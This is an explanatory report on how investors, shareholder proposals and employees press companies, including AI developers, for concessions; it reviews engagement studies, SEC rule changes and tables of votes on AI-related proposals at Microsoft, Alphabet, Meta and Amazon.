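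In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (*exit*) or stay and try to change it (*voice*). A shareholder exits by selling, and uses voice by writing to the board, voting or suing. The two often work together, because managers pay more attention to people who could leave. OpenAI's staff used both in November 2023, when they demanded Sam Altman's return and threatened to go to Microsoft. An index fund relies mostly on voice, because it must hold whatever is in its index.

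### From a private letter to a settlement

Engagement begins with choosing what to request. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, sets its priorities by considering how much an issue matters financially, how severe the risk is and how much money it has in the company, according to its *Responsible investment 2025*. A good request is also specific enough for both sides to tell whether the company has met it. Any developer can agree to "take AI safety seriously", but nobody can check whether it has done so. A request to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests for every new model by June is easier to check, though also easier to refuse.

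The investor then writes to the company and asks for a meeting. NBIM held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025, including 193 at board level. Keeping the talks private suits both sides at this stage, because managers can change course without appearing to give in, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to learn who asked for what.

If the talks stall, the investor can escalate, often by filing a *shareholder proposal*, a request that a shareholder puts to a usually advisory vote at the annual meeting. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of religious and other investors, describes filing as a step for when dialogue becomes unproductive (*Catalyzing Corporate Change*, 2025). Filing sets a deadline, because the company must decide before it prints the ballot whether to negotiate, allow the vote or try to exclude the proposal. Campaigners who own no shares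 can publish an open letter or talk to journalists, and employees can organise a petition or a walkout.

Some shareholders go to court. In December 2025, New York City's pension funds used a shareholder proposal to ask AT&T to publish a breakdown of its workforce by race, ethnicity and sex. AT&T left the proposal off its ballot, the funds sued, and the company then agreed to include it, according to CIO's *AT&T Agrees to Allow Shareholder Proposal Submitted by NYC Pension Funds*. The funds owned $209 million of AT&T stock, roughly 0.1% of the company.

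In a typical settlement, the company promises some of what the investor wanted and the investor withdraws the proposal. ICCR's members filed 347 proposals for the 2025 season and withdrew 66 of them, or 19%, after agreements. For 2026, ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026) counts 58 such withdrawals out of 436 proposals, or 13%. The drop may reflect the mix of proposals rather than companies being less willing to settle, because one member filed most of the 255 governance proposals in the 2026 total, and those may rarely end in agreement.

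A withdrawal can also mean that the shareholder backed down. Bloomberg Government's *Shareholders Surprised By Company Engagement Post-SEC Flight* notes that shareholders sometimes scale back their plans to avoid the embarrassment of a low vote. The same article covers what happened after November 2025, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) largely stopped ruling on whether companies could leave proposals off the ballot. James McRitchie, the shareholder who sued Meta's leaders, said he had withdrawn about half of his proposals after reaching agreements, up from about 40% the year before and 20% in earlier years. He thinks companies want to avoid both a vote and the risk of using the new procedure.

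Amazon seems to mind the risk less. In 2025, four of the twelve proposals it tried to exclude reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven and none reached a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. A shareholder's threat to file a proposal is therefore less effective against Amazon than it was.

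After a settlement, the investor still has to check that the company does what it promised and keeps doing it. AT&T began publishing its workforce data in 2021, after a similar proposal the previous year, and stopped in 2024, so the New York funds were asking for something that shareholders had already won once. Alphabet may have made a similar reversal. A shareholder's statement in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* claims that the company formally gave board committees oversight of civil and human rights in 2020 and removed it in October 2025. (PRI, the Principles for Responsible Investment, is an investor network that keeps a database of proposals.)

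### When agreement is cheaper than refusal

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, borrows a definition of bargaining power from labour economics. By this definition, a party's power to win a concession depends on how much it can make the other side lose if they fail to agree, and on how well it can bear its own losses.

Suppose a concession would cost the company C. Its managers believe that refusing would bring a probability p of a loss L, such as a customer boycott, a lawsuit or a defeat at the annual meeting. If they care only about the money, they concede when

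C < p × L

Suppose an investor asks for a safety report that would cost $2 million to produce. The managers see a 10% chance that refusing would lead to a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so they publish the report. If the same investor asks them to delay a release, and the delay would cost $500 million, they refuse. They would refuse even if they were certain to lose the $50 million. At a 10% chance, the investor would have to threaten a loss of more than $5 billion to win the delay.

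The managers also have to believe the threat. An investor has reason to carry it out only if the investor's expected gain exceeds the cost. For example, a fund that owns 1% of the company might threaten a public campaign that would cost the fund $1 million. The campaign would have a one-in-five chance of forcing a change that raises the company's value by $200 million. The fund's expected gain is 1% of a fifth of $200 million, or $400,000, so it would lose $600,000 on average by going ahead, and managers who work this out will treat the threat as a bluff.

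A party without control can make such a threat believable in several ways. A fund that negotiates with hundreds of companies may accept a loss on one campaign so that the other companies take it seriously. Several investors can share the cost. A nonprofit that cares about safety for its own sake doesn't need a higher share price to recover what it spends, and may welcome the publicity.

In this condition, the probability p is the difference that refusal makes. If campaigners would attack the company whether or not it published the report, the $2 million would buy no protection. This is one reason investors offer to withdraw their proposals in return for a concession. Managers may also fear that one concession will invite many more requests, which raises C. Directors who might lose their seats could give way to protect their own positions, even if the issue would hardly affect the company's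 profits.

Requests that are easy to grant should succeed most often, and disclosure is usually easy. For example, Manifest (2026) reports that the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative American group, dropped its request for a report on the financial effects of a company's renewable energy programme after the company agreed to improve some wording in its disclosures.

Even a request that is easy to grant can fail if the company loses nothing by refusing. An Alphabet shareholder wanted the board's audit committee to take formal responsibility for overseeing AI, which would have required adding a few sentences to the committee's charter. Alphabet let the proposal go to a vote, and few shareholders supported it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together defeat any such proposal, so shareholders need pressure from outside the annual meeting, such as from customers, employees, regulators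 or courts.

This is discouraging for AI safety because some of the most valuable precautions, such as holding back a dangerous model, are also expensive. Asking for a conditional promise partly solves the problem. Suppose a developer promises to delay a release by six months if its model fails a certain test, the delay would cost $500 million, and the developer puts the chance of failure at 0.5%. The promise has an expected cost of only $2.5 million, so the developer might make it to avoid the $5 million expected loss in the earlier example. But if the model fails, keeping the promise costs the full $500 million, and the managers will be tempted to break it unless breaking it would cost even more. Anthropic's pledge to pause training, which it dropped in February 2026, was a conditional promise.

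### Replies, disclosures, policies and changes in conduct

Concessions differ a lot in how much they change. For example, investors might ask a developer to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The table lists four possible results, in order of how much each establishes.

| Result | What the developer does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Writes that it takes biological risks seriously | Nothing else happens |
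| Disclosure | Publishes how it tests its models for dangerous biological knowledge | The tests may be poor, or managers may ignore the results |
| Policy | Promises to withhold any model that fails the tests | It may reinterpret or drop the promise |
| Verified change | Withholds a model that failed until the problem is fixed, as an outside assessor confirms | It may behave differently next time |

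A company can skip steps, and a higher step isn't always better. A detailed disclosure about a serious danger may do more good than a verified change to something trivial. Disclosure can also strengthen later requests, because it gives customers, lawyers and regulators evidence to use against the company.

The success rate for engagement depends on which results count as success. In its *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025), the fund manager Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) judged 58% of its objectives in talks with heavy polluters fully or partly successful. The rate was 83% for objectives such as telling a company what NBIM expected of it, but 26% for getting better disclosure and 22% for getting a new policy or target.

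The last two figures look similar only because NBIM thought it was too early to judge many of the cases. Leaving those out, it had made progress on about 68% of its disclosure objectives and 36% of its policy objectives. This fits the idea that disclosure is cheaper to grant, although the unfinished cases could change the picture. (NBIM also graded its own work, and it has an obvious interest in finding that its work succeeds.)

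Changes in conduct seem even harder to win. NBIM cites a 2024 study by Derrien and colleagues, which found that engagement over climate risk led more companies to disclose information and adopt science-based targets. But the companies cut emissions only from their own operations and the energy they bought, not from the rest of their supply chains or the use of their products.

### What the statistical studies found

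The best-known study, *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015), uses the private records of one large investor with a strong commitment to responsible investment. The records cover 2,152 engagement sequences at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. A sequence is a series of contacts with one company about one issue, and it counted as a success if the company made the change the investor wanted.

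The investor succeeded in 18% of the sequences. Karakaş's summary, also titled *Active Ownership* (2015), reports that the investor did better on corporate governance (24%) than on environmental and social issues (13%). A success took two or three contacts and nearly a year and a half on average. That is slow for anyone trying to influence a particular AI model, which the developer may have replaced by then.

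The pattern of successes fits the bargaining condition fairly well. Companies conceded more often if they had a reputation to protect, which makes refusing more damaging, and if they had the capacity to make the change, which makes agreeing easier. Help from other investors and interested groups mattered most for environmental and social requests. Karakaş attributes some of these differences to the cost of environmental and social improvements.

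After successful engagements, the companies' shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1% over the year from the first contact. After unsuccessful ones, the shares did about as well as expected. Engagement may have made the companies more valuable, or companies with improving prospects may have found it easier to agree. Comparing successes with failures before and after the engagement rules out some explanations, but it can't rule out the second of these, because the investor chose which companies to approach and the companies chose whether to agree.

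A later study by Dimson, Karakaş and Li examined 1,671 dialogues that the PRI had arranged since 2006 between groups of investors and 964 companies in 63 countries. The investors succeeded in 428 of the 1,016 dialogues with a known result, or 42%. The rate falls to 26% if all the dialogues with missing results failed. PRI staff judged success against criteria they had set at the start of each project, which is better than setting them afterwards.

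Dimson and colleagues found that success rates were about a third higher when one investor led the talks for the group, and higher still if the leader was headquartered in the company's region. A leader may make a group's threats more believable, or investors may volunteer to lead the talks they expect to win. Investors asked for better reporting on the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for responsible business, in 670 of the dialogues, and the PRI recorded only 71 successes. Some of the other results may be missing, but asking for a report doesn't seem to achieve much by itself, even though the request is cheap to meet.

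None of these figures shows how many companies would have made the change anyway. NBIM tried to find out by comparing companies it had approached about climate change with companies it had not. It matched each of 59 companies that had no credible net-zero emissions target when the talks began with another of similar size and emissions in the same country and industry. Of the companies NBIM had approached, 17% later adopted a target, compared with 7% of the others. The difference, about six companies, could be due to chance.

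NBIM's engaged companies were also compared with high emitters that had narrowly missed its list for engagement. Of these high emitters, 16% adopted targets after October 2021, nearly the same share as among the companies NBIM had approached. If the count starts in January 2023, their share falls to 4%. The later start is probably fairer, because NBIM began most of its talks well after October 2021, so the earlier date gives the comparison companies more time to adopt targets. Still, the result depends heavily on the start date, and NBIM says it cannot prove causation.

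An example from NBIM shows how hard it is to tell whether an investor caused a company to change. In September 2023, NBIM sent its climate expectations to a large North American steel producer and asked for a meeting. Days before the meeting, the company announced a net zero target, new interim targets and a detailed transition plan. NBIM presents this as a case of influence. Much of the work was presumably under way before the letter arrived, since a steelmaker probably can't prepare such a plan in the two months between the letter and the announcement, but NBIM's earlier years of talks with the company may have helped.

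These studies offer little direct evidence about AI, because the large samples mostly predate today's developers and climate targets are easier to define than safe models. But NBIM's success rate with technology companies was only 29%, compared with 54% to 68% in the other main sectors, which is a bad sign for investors seeking concessions from AI developers.

### Engine No. 1 and ExxonMobil

An investor that wants more than a report can try to replace directors. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, announced that it would nominate four candidates for the board. It argued that Exxon had invested its shareholders' money badly and wasn't ready for a world that burned less oil. In 2021 shareholders elected three of the four to the twelve-member board.

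Engine No. 1's own shares had almost no effect on the vote count. It won because much larger investors agreed with it. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three big index fund companies, each supported at least some of its candidates. The larger investors had financial reasons to listen, since Exxon had lost more than $22 billion in 2020 and its shares had done badly for years.

Engine No. 1's campaign at Exxon reportedly cost about $12.5 million. The firm held only 0.02% of Exxon's shares, so to earn that back on them it would have needed to raise Exxon's value by more than $60 billion. The campaign makes more sense as an investment in Engine No. 1's reputation, and the firm launched an index fund within weeks of the vote. So Exxon's managers would have been wrong to dismiss the threat just because the shareholder was small.

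It is harder to tell what the new directors achieved. Exxon announced in January 2022 that it aimed to bring emissions from its own operations to net zero by 2050, but other oil companies had made similar commitments under the same public pressure. In 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Nobody knows what Exxon would have done with its old board, and three directors out of twelve could not decide anything alone.

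The same approach is possible in principle at Amazon and Microsoft, but not at Meta or Alphabet, where the founders could outvote the challengers. A campaign for AI safety would also need a different argument, because Engine No. 1 told investors that Exxon's strategy was losing them money, and many of the same investors have profited from the rush to build AI.

### Requests to AI companies

NBIM, which manages Norway's wealth fund, has stakes in nearly 9,000 companies and owns about 1.5% of all listed shares, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). It published its expectations on AI in August 2023. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho want boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and to have enough expertise to oversee it. They also want companies to be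 able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to give auditors or regulators the information to verify this.

In the document, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, NBIM's chief executive and head of governance, also ask for additional controls on systems that could seriously harm people or society, and for independent checks and regular audits. They don't specify what the controls should be or when a company should hold back a model, so a developer could accept the whole document and still disagree with NBIM about a particular release.

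Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) shared its views with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings. In 2024 it also discussed responsible AI with 15 technology and consumer companies, some that develop AI and some that only use it. NBIM's *Thematic dialogues in 2024* lists three aims for these talks but reports no results: to convey NBIM's view, to understand how the companies manage risk, and to encourage them to investigate and manage the dangers. The first two aims require little of a company, and in its climate work NBIM fully or partly achieved 83% of objectives like the first and 60% of those like the second.

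NBIM also has limited means of pressing harder. It acknowledges that as a minority investor it "cannot direct companies to take action". It sees shareholder proposals as useful when talks fail, but votes against many that it considers too prescriptive or unimportant to the business. IPE (2026) reports that NBIM supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before. In November 2025, Norway's government suspended new ethical exclusions from the fund while a committee reviewed the rules, which removed the threat of exclusion, at least for a time.

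Investors have won some agreements about AI. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, agreed to publish a report on the ethical guidelines, limits and complaint procedures for its use of AI, and the shareholder withdrew its proposal, according to PRI's *AI Governance at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated*. UnitedHealth uses AI but does not develop the most advanced models. PRI's *Cybersecurity Defenses for AI-Enabled Threats at CVS Health Corp* lists a proposal about AI and cybersecurity at the pharmacy company CVS as withdrawn, but that status alone doesn't show that CVS gave anything in return.

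Investors have reached at least one related agreement with a developer. In October 2021 they withdrew a shareholder proposal at Microsoft after the company agreed to commission an independent review of how its technology affects human rights when police and other government agencies use it. The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the review, which gave investors an outside assessment rather than only Microsoft's own account. The agreement didn't require Microsoft to give up any contract.

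Other requests haven't led to a conversation. *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023), by Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises investors on technology issues, reports that neither Amazon nor Alphabet got in touch about any of the proposals the nonprofit supported that year. Alphabet's founders can't lose a shareholder vote if they vote together. Amazon has no such protection, so its silence suggests that a company can also ignore shareholders when it expects most of them to vote with the board.

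There seems to be no documented case of investors' engagement leading a developer to delay a model or strengthen its safeguards against a catastrophe. Private talks could have done so without outsiders hearing of it. But investors like to publicise their successes, and the agreements they have announced are mostly about reports.

Employees have won a bigger change at a developer than investors are known to have won. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes such successes partly to the shortage of AI specialists, who could easily find other jobs and were expensive to replace. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, so Google had much more to lose from resignations than from dropping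 the contract.

Google also published AI principles that June, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Two months later, employees learned that the company was working on a censored search engine for China, and two of them complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

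## Shareholder proposals and votes on AI

Most talks between investors and companies are private, but a shareholder proposal that reaches the ballot leaves a public record of what investors asked for and how many agreed. Since 2023, shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have voted on more than 20 AI proposals, and every one has failed. At Alphabet and Meta, the totals understate support among other shareholders because the founders' votes outweigh everyone else's.

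### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a company sends shareholders a proxy statement describing what they will vote on, and a card for voting without attending. Rule 14a-8 of the SEC, the US markets regulator, requires the company to include an eligible shareholder's proposal in both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). The company pays to send the proposal to the other shareholders, so even a small investor, such as a convent, can put a proposal to every Microsoft shareholder.

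An SEC rule lets shareholders file a proposal only if they have owned voting shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Investors who first bought Anthropic shares when trading began in November 2026 can't file until November 2027 at the earliest. The rule doesn't help outsiders file proposals at OpenAI, whose shares don't trade publicly.

A company can exclude a shareholder proposal on any of 13 grounds, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). One is that the company has already done most of what the shareholder wants. Another is that the proposal concerns "ordinary business", such as which products to sell. This ground matters a lot for AI because releasing a model looks like a product decision. The SEC's staff have traditionally made an exception for important questions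 of public policy, and in January 2024 they refused to let Apple and Disney exclude requests for reports on their use of AI.

Shareholders tend to ask for a report on a risk instead of a change to a product. A proposal for a report is more likely to get on the ballot, but a winning vote might produce only a report.

Most proposals are advisory because state company law gives directors the power to manage the business. A proposal that ordered the board to delay a model could be improper under state law, so shareholders word their proposals as requests. A board can legally ignore a request even if a majority supports it, but directors who do so may face more opposition when they stand for re-election.

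A failed proposal can return the next year if it got enough votes. If shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, the proposal must have received at least 5% in the latest vote. The threshold is 15% after two votes and 25% after three or more. These percentages include the founders' votes.

A large fund manager votes at thousands of meetings a year and can't study every proposal closely, so it buys research and voting recommendations from a *proxy adviser*. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, have most of the American market. The biggest index fund companies have their own voting teams and use the recommendations as one source among several, while some smaller managers follow the advice almost automatically.

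It is hard to tell how many votes a proxy adviser changes, because the adviser and its clients may oppose a proposal for the same reasons. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling regulators to examine the advisers, which he accused of promoting political agendas. Glass Lewis had already announced that it would stop giving clients a single standard set of recommendations from 2027.

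### The SEC withdraws

Until 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a *no-action letter*, which said that the staff would not recommend action against the company for excluding it. The staff in effect decided these disputes, and both sides generally accepted their answer.

In November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop judging most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the proxy season ending in September 2026. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025) reports that they cited limited time and resources after a long government shutdown. A company could still get a letter of no objection by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, which the staff would accept without checking. *Filling The Void* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, likens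 this to a rubber stamp.

The staff kept one exception, for proposals that a company considered improper under state law, but no company used it during the season. In August 2026 the staff ended both the exception and the letters of no objection, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal, but the staff will not reply.

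Investors objected at both stages. In January, the Council of Institutional Investors asked for a reversal before the season ended, in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026). ICCR, a coalition of religious investors, complained in its *Statement on the SEC’s Decision to Discontinue Responding to No-Action Requests* (2026) that the August decision took an orderly process away from both companies and shareholders.

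The 2026 proxy season was calmer than critics had feared. A&O Shearman found no sign of companies excluding proposals recklessly. Shareholders filed six lawsuits over exclusions, though such lawsuits had been rare for decades. Three settled, one went in the shareholder's favor, and two went mostly in the companies' favor.

Shareholders submitted 627 proposals, 19% fewer than in 2025, and social proposals fell from 209 to 141. A&O Shearman suggests that some shareholders avoided environmental and social subjects because the risk of exclusion was too high. If so, a count of exclusions misses part of the policy's effect, because it leaves out proposals that shareholders decided not to file.

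On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, its rule on shareholder proposals, which dates from 1942. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave such proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. The commission now believes that Congress never gave it the authority for the rule. It acknowledges the rule's age but says that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026).

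The SEC also argues that proposals cost companies money, rarely win a majority and often serve interests that most shareholders don't share. The point about majorities is weak at a company like Meta, where a proposal can fail even if most shareholders other than the founder support it. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the SEC also complains that the rule gives filers more bargaining power. The SEC is right about this, but investors would call that bargaining power the rule's main benefit.

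Without the rule, a shareholder who had no right under state law or the company's bylaws to include a proposal in the company's voting materials would have to prepare and send out separate ones. The company could also vote the proxies it had collected against the proposal, except where a shareholder had ticked a box forbidding this. It would then cost a small investor far more to carry out a threat to force a vote.

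The public could comment on the SEC's proposal until 20 November. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner says that adoption is likely, because Republicans appointed all the current commissioners, and that it may lead to lawsuits. A&O Shearman doubts that a final decision will affect the 2027 proxy season. Microsoft has agreed to keep shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

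### What Texas allows SpaceX to require

SpaceX is incorporated and headquartered in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies set much higher barriers to shareholder proposals. If a company adopts the limits in its governing documents, a shareholder making a proposal must have held at least $1 million or 3% of its voting shares for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The limits don't cover nominations of directors.

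A large pension fund could easily meet the $1 million test, but most of the individuals and religious orders that file AI proposals could not. The solicitation rule would probably be the larger burden. At a company where Elon Musk holds more than a third of the votes, a shareholder couldn't reach the holders of 67% of the votes without soliciting him.

It is unsettled whether a Texas company can enforce these limits against a shareholder who qualifies under Rule 14a-8. If the SEC abolishes the rule, that conflict would disappear and the limits would apply at any Texas company that had adopted them. At SpaceX, the limits would mostly reduce the publicity and bargaining power that shareholders get from proposals, because Musk can defeat a proposal anyway.

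### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The *independent vote* is the percentage of votes in favour, excluding those of founders and insiders. At Microsoft it is close to the total vote, because no insider has a large block of shares. At Amazon, excluding founder Jeff Bezos, who owns less than a tenth of the company, would raise the highest result by only a couple of percentage points.

The figures for Microsoft's 2025 meeting are the final counts from Microsoft (2025). Alphabet's 2025 and 2026 figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which tabulates the company's official filings. Meta's 2026 figures come from *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post based on Meta's filing. Amazon's 2025 and 2026 results and Meta's 2025 total come from Glass Lewis. The 2023 and 2024 figures are rounded. A dash means the published tallies don't identify the filer.

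| Meeting | Request | Filer | Total support | Independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | About 21% | Close to total |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | AFL-CIO, a union federation | About 10% | Close to total |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | About 17% | About half |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | About 18% | About half |
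| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) | About 36% | Close to total |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | – | 20.1% | Close to total |
| Meta, May 2025 | Report on AI data use | NLPC | 9.9% | About 32% |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on AI data use | NLPC | 12.3% | About 38% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI data use | NLPC | 13.4% | Close to total |
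| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship by generative AI | – | 0.7% | Close to total |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | – | 8.8% | Close to total |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights checks | 60 shareholders | 26.3% | Close to total |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | – | 18.4% | Close to total |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Workers' advisory council on AI | – | 0.001% | Close to total |
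| Meta, May 2026 | Report on AI data use | NLPC | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Climate commitments and data centres | – | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | – | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI data use | NLPC | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Climate goals and data centres | Trillium and others | 7.3% | 22.6% |
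| Alphabet, June 2026 | Audit committee oversight of AI | A United Church of Canada pension plan | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The independent figures for Meta and Alphabet in 2025 assume the same turnout as in 2026.

Microsoft set its 2026 shareholder meeting for 8 December. The board opposes all four shareholder proposals on the ballot, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). The proposals concern climate disclosure, human rights checks, Microsoft's data operations in conflict regions, and splitting the jobs of chairman and chief executive.

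### Working out the independent vote

Meta's 2026 vote on AI data use shows how the calculation works. If F is the number of votes in favour, A the number against and Z the number Mark Zuckerberg holds, then

total support = F / (F + A)

independent vote = F / (F + A − Z)

The percentages in *Meta AGM Results* imply about 505 million votes in favour and 4.45 billion against, or 10.2% support. Zuckerberg held 3.419 billion votes. Without them, the proposal had 32.9% of the remaining 1.536 billion votes.

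This assumes Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal. He can't have voted many of them for it, because the votes in favour totalled less than 15% of his holding.

Estimates of support among Meta's independent shareholders also depend on turnout. Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the voting power, and other shareholders cast only about 70% of their votes for or against this proposal. Dividing 10.2% by the remaining 39.2% gives 26%, which is too low because it assumes that everybody else voted as fully as he did. If all the missing votes had gone against the proposal, independent support would have been about 23%, but nobody knows how those shareholders would have voted.

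Alphabet's figure is less certain because the company doesn't publish results by share class. The estimate of 37.6% excludes all Class B shares, which have ten votes each, and assumes that their holders all opposed the proposal. Excluding only Larry Page's and Sergey Brin's votes gives about 31%. The true figure depends on how the other Class B holders voted.

The founders' votes also make it harder to resubmit a proposal. At Meta's 2026 turnout, a proposal would need about 16% of the independent vote to reach the 5% threshold, 48% to reach 15%, and 81% to reach 25%. Shareholders voted on the data-use proposals at Meta and Alphabet in both 2025 and 2026, and each finished below 15%. Both companies therefore appear free to exclude them in 2027, even though around a third of independent votes supported them.

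Microsoft's data-use proposal also fell below 15% at its second vote, which may explain why it isn't on the 2026 ballot. The two human rights requests, which got 26.3% and 27.5% in 2025, are on the ballot again.

### What shareholders asked about

The data-use proposals deal mainly with how companies obtain their training data. The National Legal and Policy Center (2025) asked Microsoft for a report on the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data", including risks to public welfare. The misinformation proposals concern what happens when AI produces convincing falsehoods, and the climate and water proposals concern the effects of data centres.

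Microsoft's human rights proposal deals more directly with physical harm. It concerns whether customers, including armed forces, misuse the company's AI and cloud services to commit abuses, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Such misuse can kill people, but the proposal is about who uses Microsoft's technology and for what, and would apply equally to ordinary data storage.

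The severe risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models, include helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out major cyberattacks and escaping human control. None of the 22 proposals in the table was specifically about these risks. The Alphabet proposal on the audit committee could have covered them, but it didn't specify any test or safeguard.

The low votes are therefore weak evidence of what investors think about catastrophic risk. An investor might want Google to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge but see no use in a report on water. Shareholders at these four companies' meetings had no vote on whether a developer should publish its dangerous-capability tests or let an outsider confirm that it had fixed a problem before release.

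The wording of a request seems to matter more than who files it. A neutrally worded request on data from NLPC, a conservative group, had the highest independent support of any AI proposal in 2026. By contrast, Microsoft's shareholders gave 0.69% support to a request about AI bias against religious or political views, according to PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*.

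### Why support fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Investors may have thought the proposals were getting worse, fund managers may have given in to political pressure, or shareholders may have become happier with how the companies handle AI.

Weaker proposals explain most of the latest drop. The ten 2026 results in the table for these three companies average 7.6%, the same as Glass Lewis's figure. Without the two least popular proposals, on water at Alphabet and the workers' council at Amazon, the average is 9.3%, close to the previous year's. The data-use proposals got almost the same support in both years, and support for Amazon's climate proposal fell by less than two percentage points.

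The larger fall in support came earlier, and a change in the mix of proposals can't explain all of it. At Microsoft, support for a report on AI data fell from about 36% to 13.4% in one year. At Alphabet, requests about misinformation got about half as much support in 2026 as in 2024, although the filers and some of the wording had changed.

Political pressure is a plausible cause of that earlier fall. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned investors with more than 5% of a company that they could lose the simpler disclosure rules for passive owners if they pressed its managers too hard, for example by tying votes on directors to a change in policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the warning. Republican state officials had also sued both firms and State Street over their climate activities.

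But BlackRock had begun supporting fewer proposals well before then. It supported 47% of environmental and social proposals in the 2021 season and about 4% in 2024, when AI proposals received an average of 21.4% of the vote. It gave the poor quality of many proposals as one reason, but that is hard to separate from politics, because a manager under political pressure has a strong incentive to find fault with proposals. Norway's wealth fund, which is not accountable to American politicians, also cut its support for sustainability proposals by more than half in 2025.

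Fund managers are still willing to oppose boards on some issues. In 2026, an estimated 96% of independent votes at Alphabet and 85% at Meta supported proposals to give every share one vote. These proposals concern shareholders' own rights, a much safer subject politically than climate or human rights.

The same votes are evidence that shareholders aren't simply content, since Alphabet's executive pay plan got only about 41% of the votes outside Class B. They may still be satisfied with how Alphabet handles AI, or at least with the profits from AI. But an investor who votes against a report might equally think Alphabet has a problem that another report won't fix.

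Support for AI proposals has probably fallen since 2024 both because fund managers have become less willing to back them and because the proposals are weaker. The explanation that shareholders are satisfied has the least direct evidence. American funds have to publish how they voted, and those records would allow a better test. If the managers under the most political pressure changed their votes on identical proposals and others did not, politics would be the more likely explanation.

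### The companies' answers, and what changed afterwards

Boards usually reply that they already do what the shareholder wants. Alphabet told shareholders that its data governance provided comprehensive oversight, its AI Principles reduced the danger of misinformation, and its sustainability reports covered water. Microsoft's board also pointed to existing programmes and safeguards when it opposed three proposals on AI risks in 2024, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks to its business*.

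This is a fair answer to a request for a policy that already exists, but it is less convincing when shareholders ask whether the policy works. In the human rights proposal at Microsoft, for example, shareholders accept that the company checks for abuses and ask it to assess whether the checks are effective.

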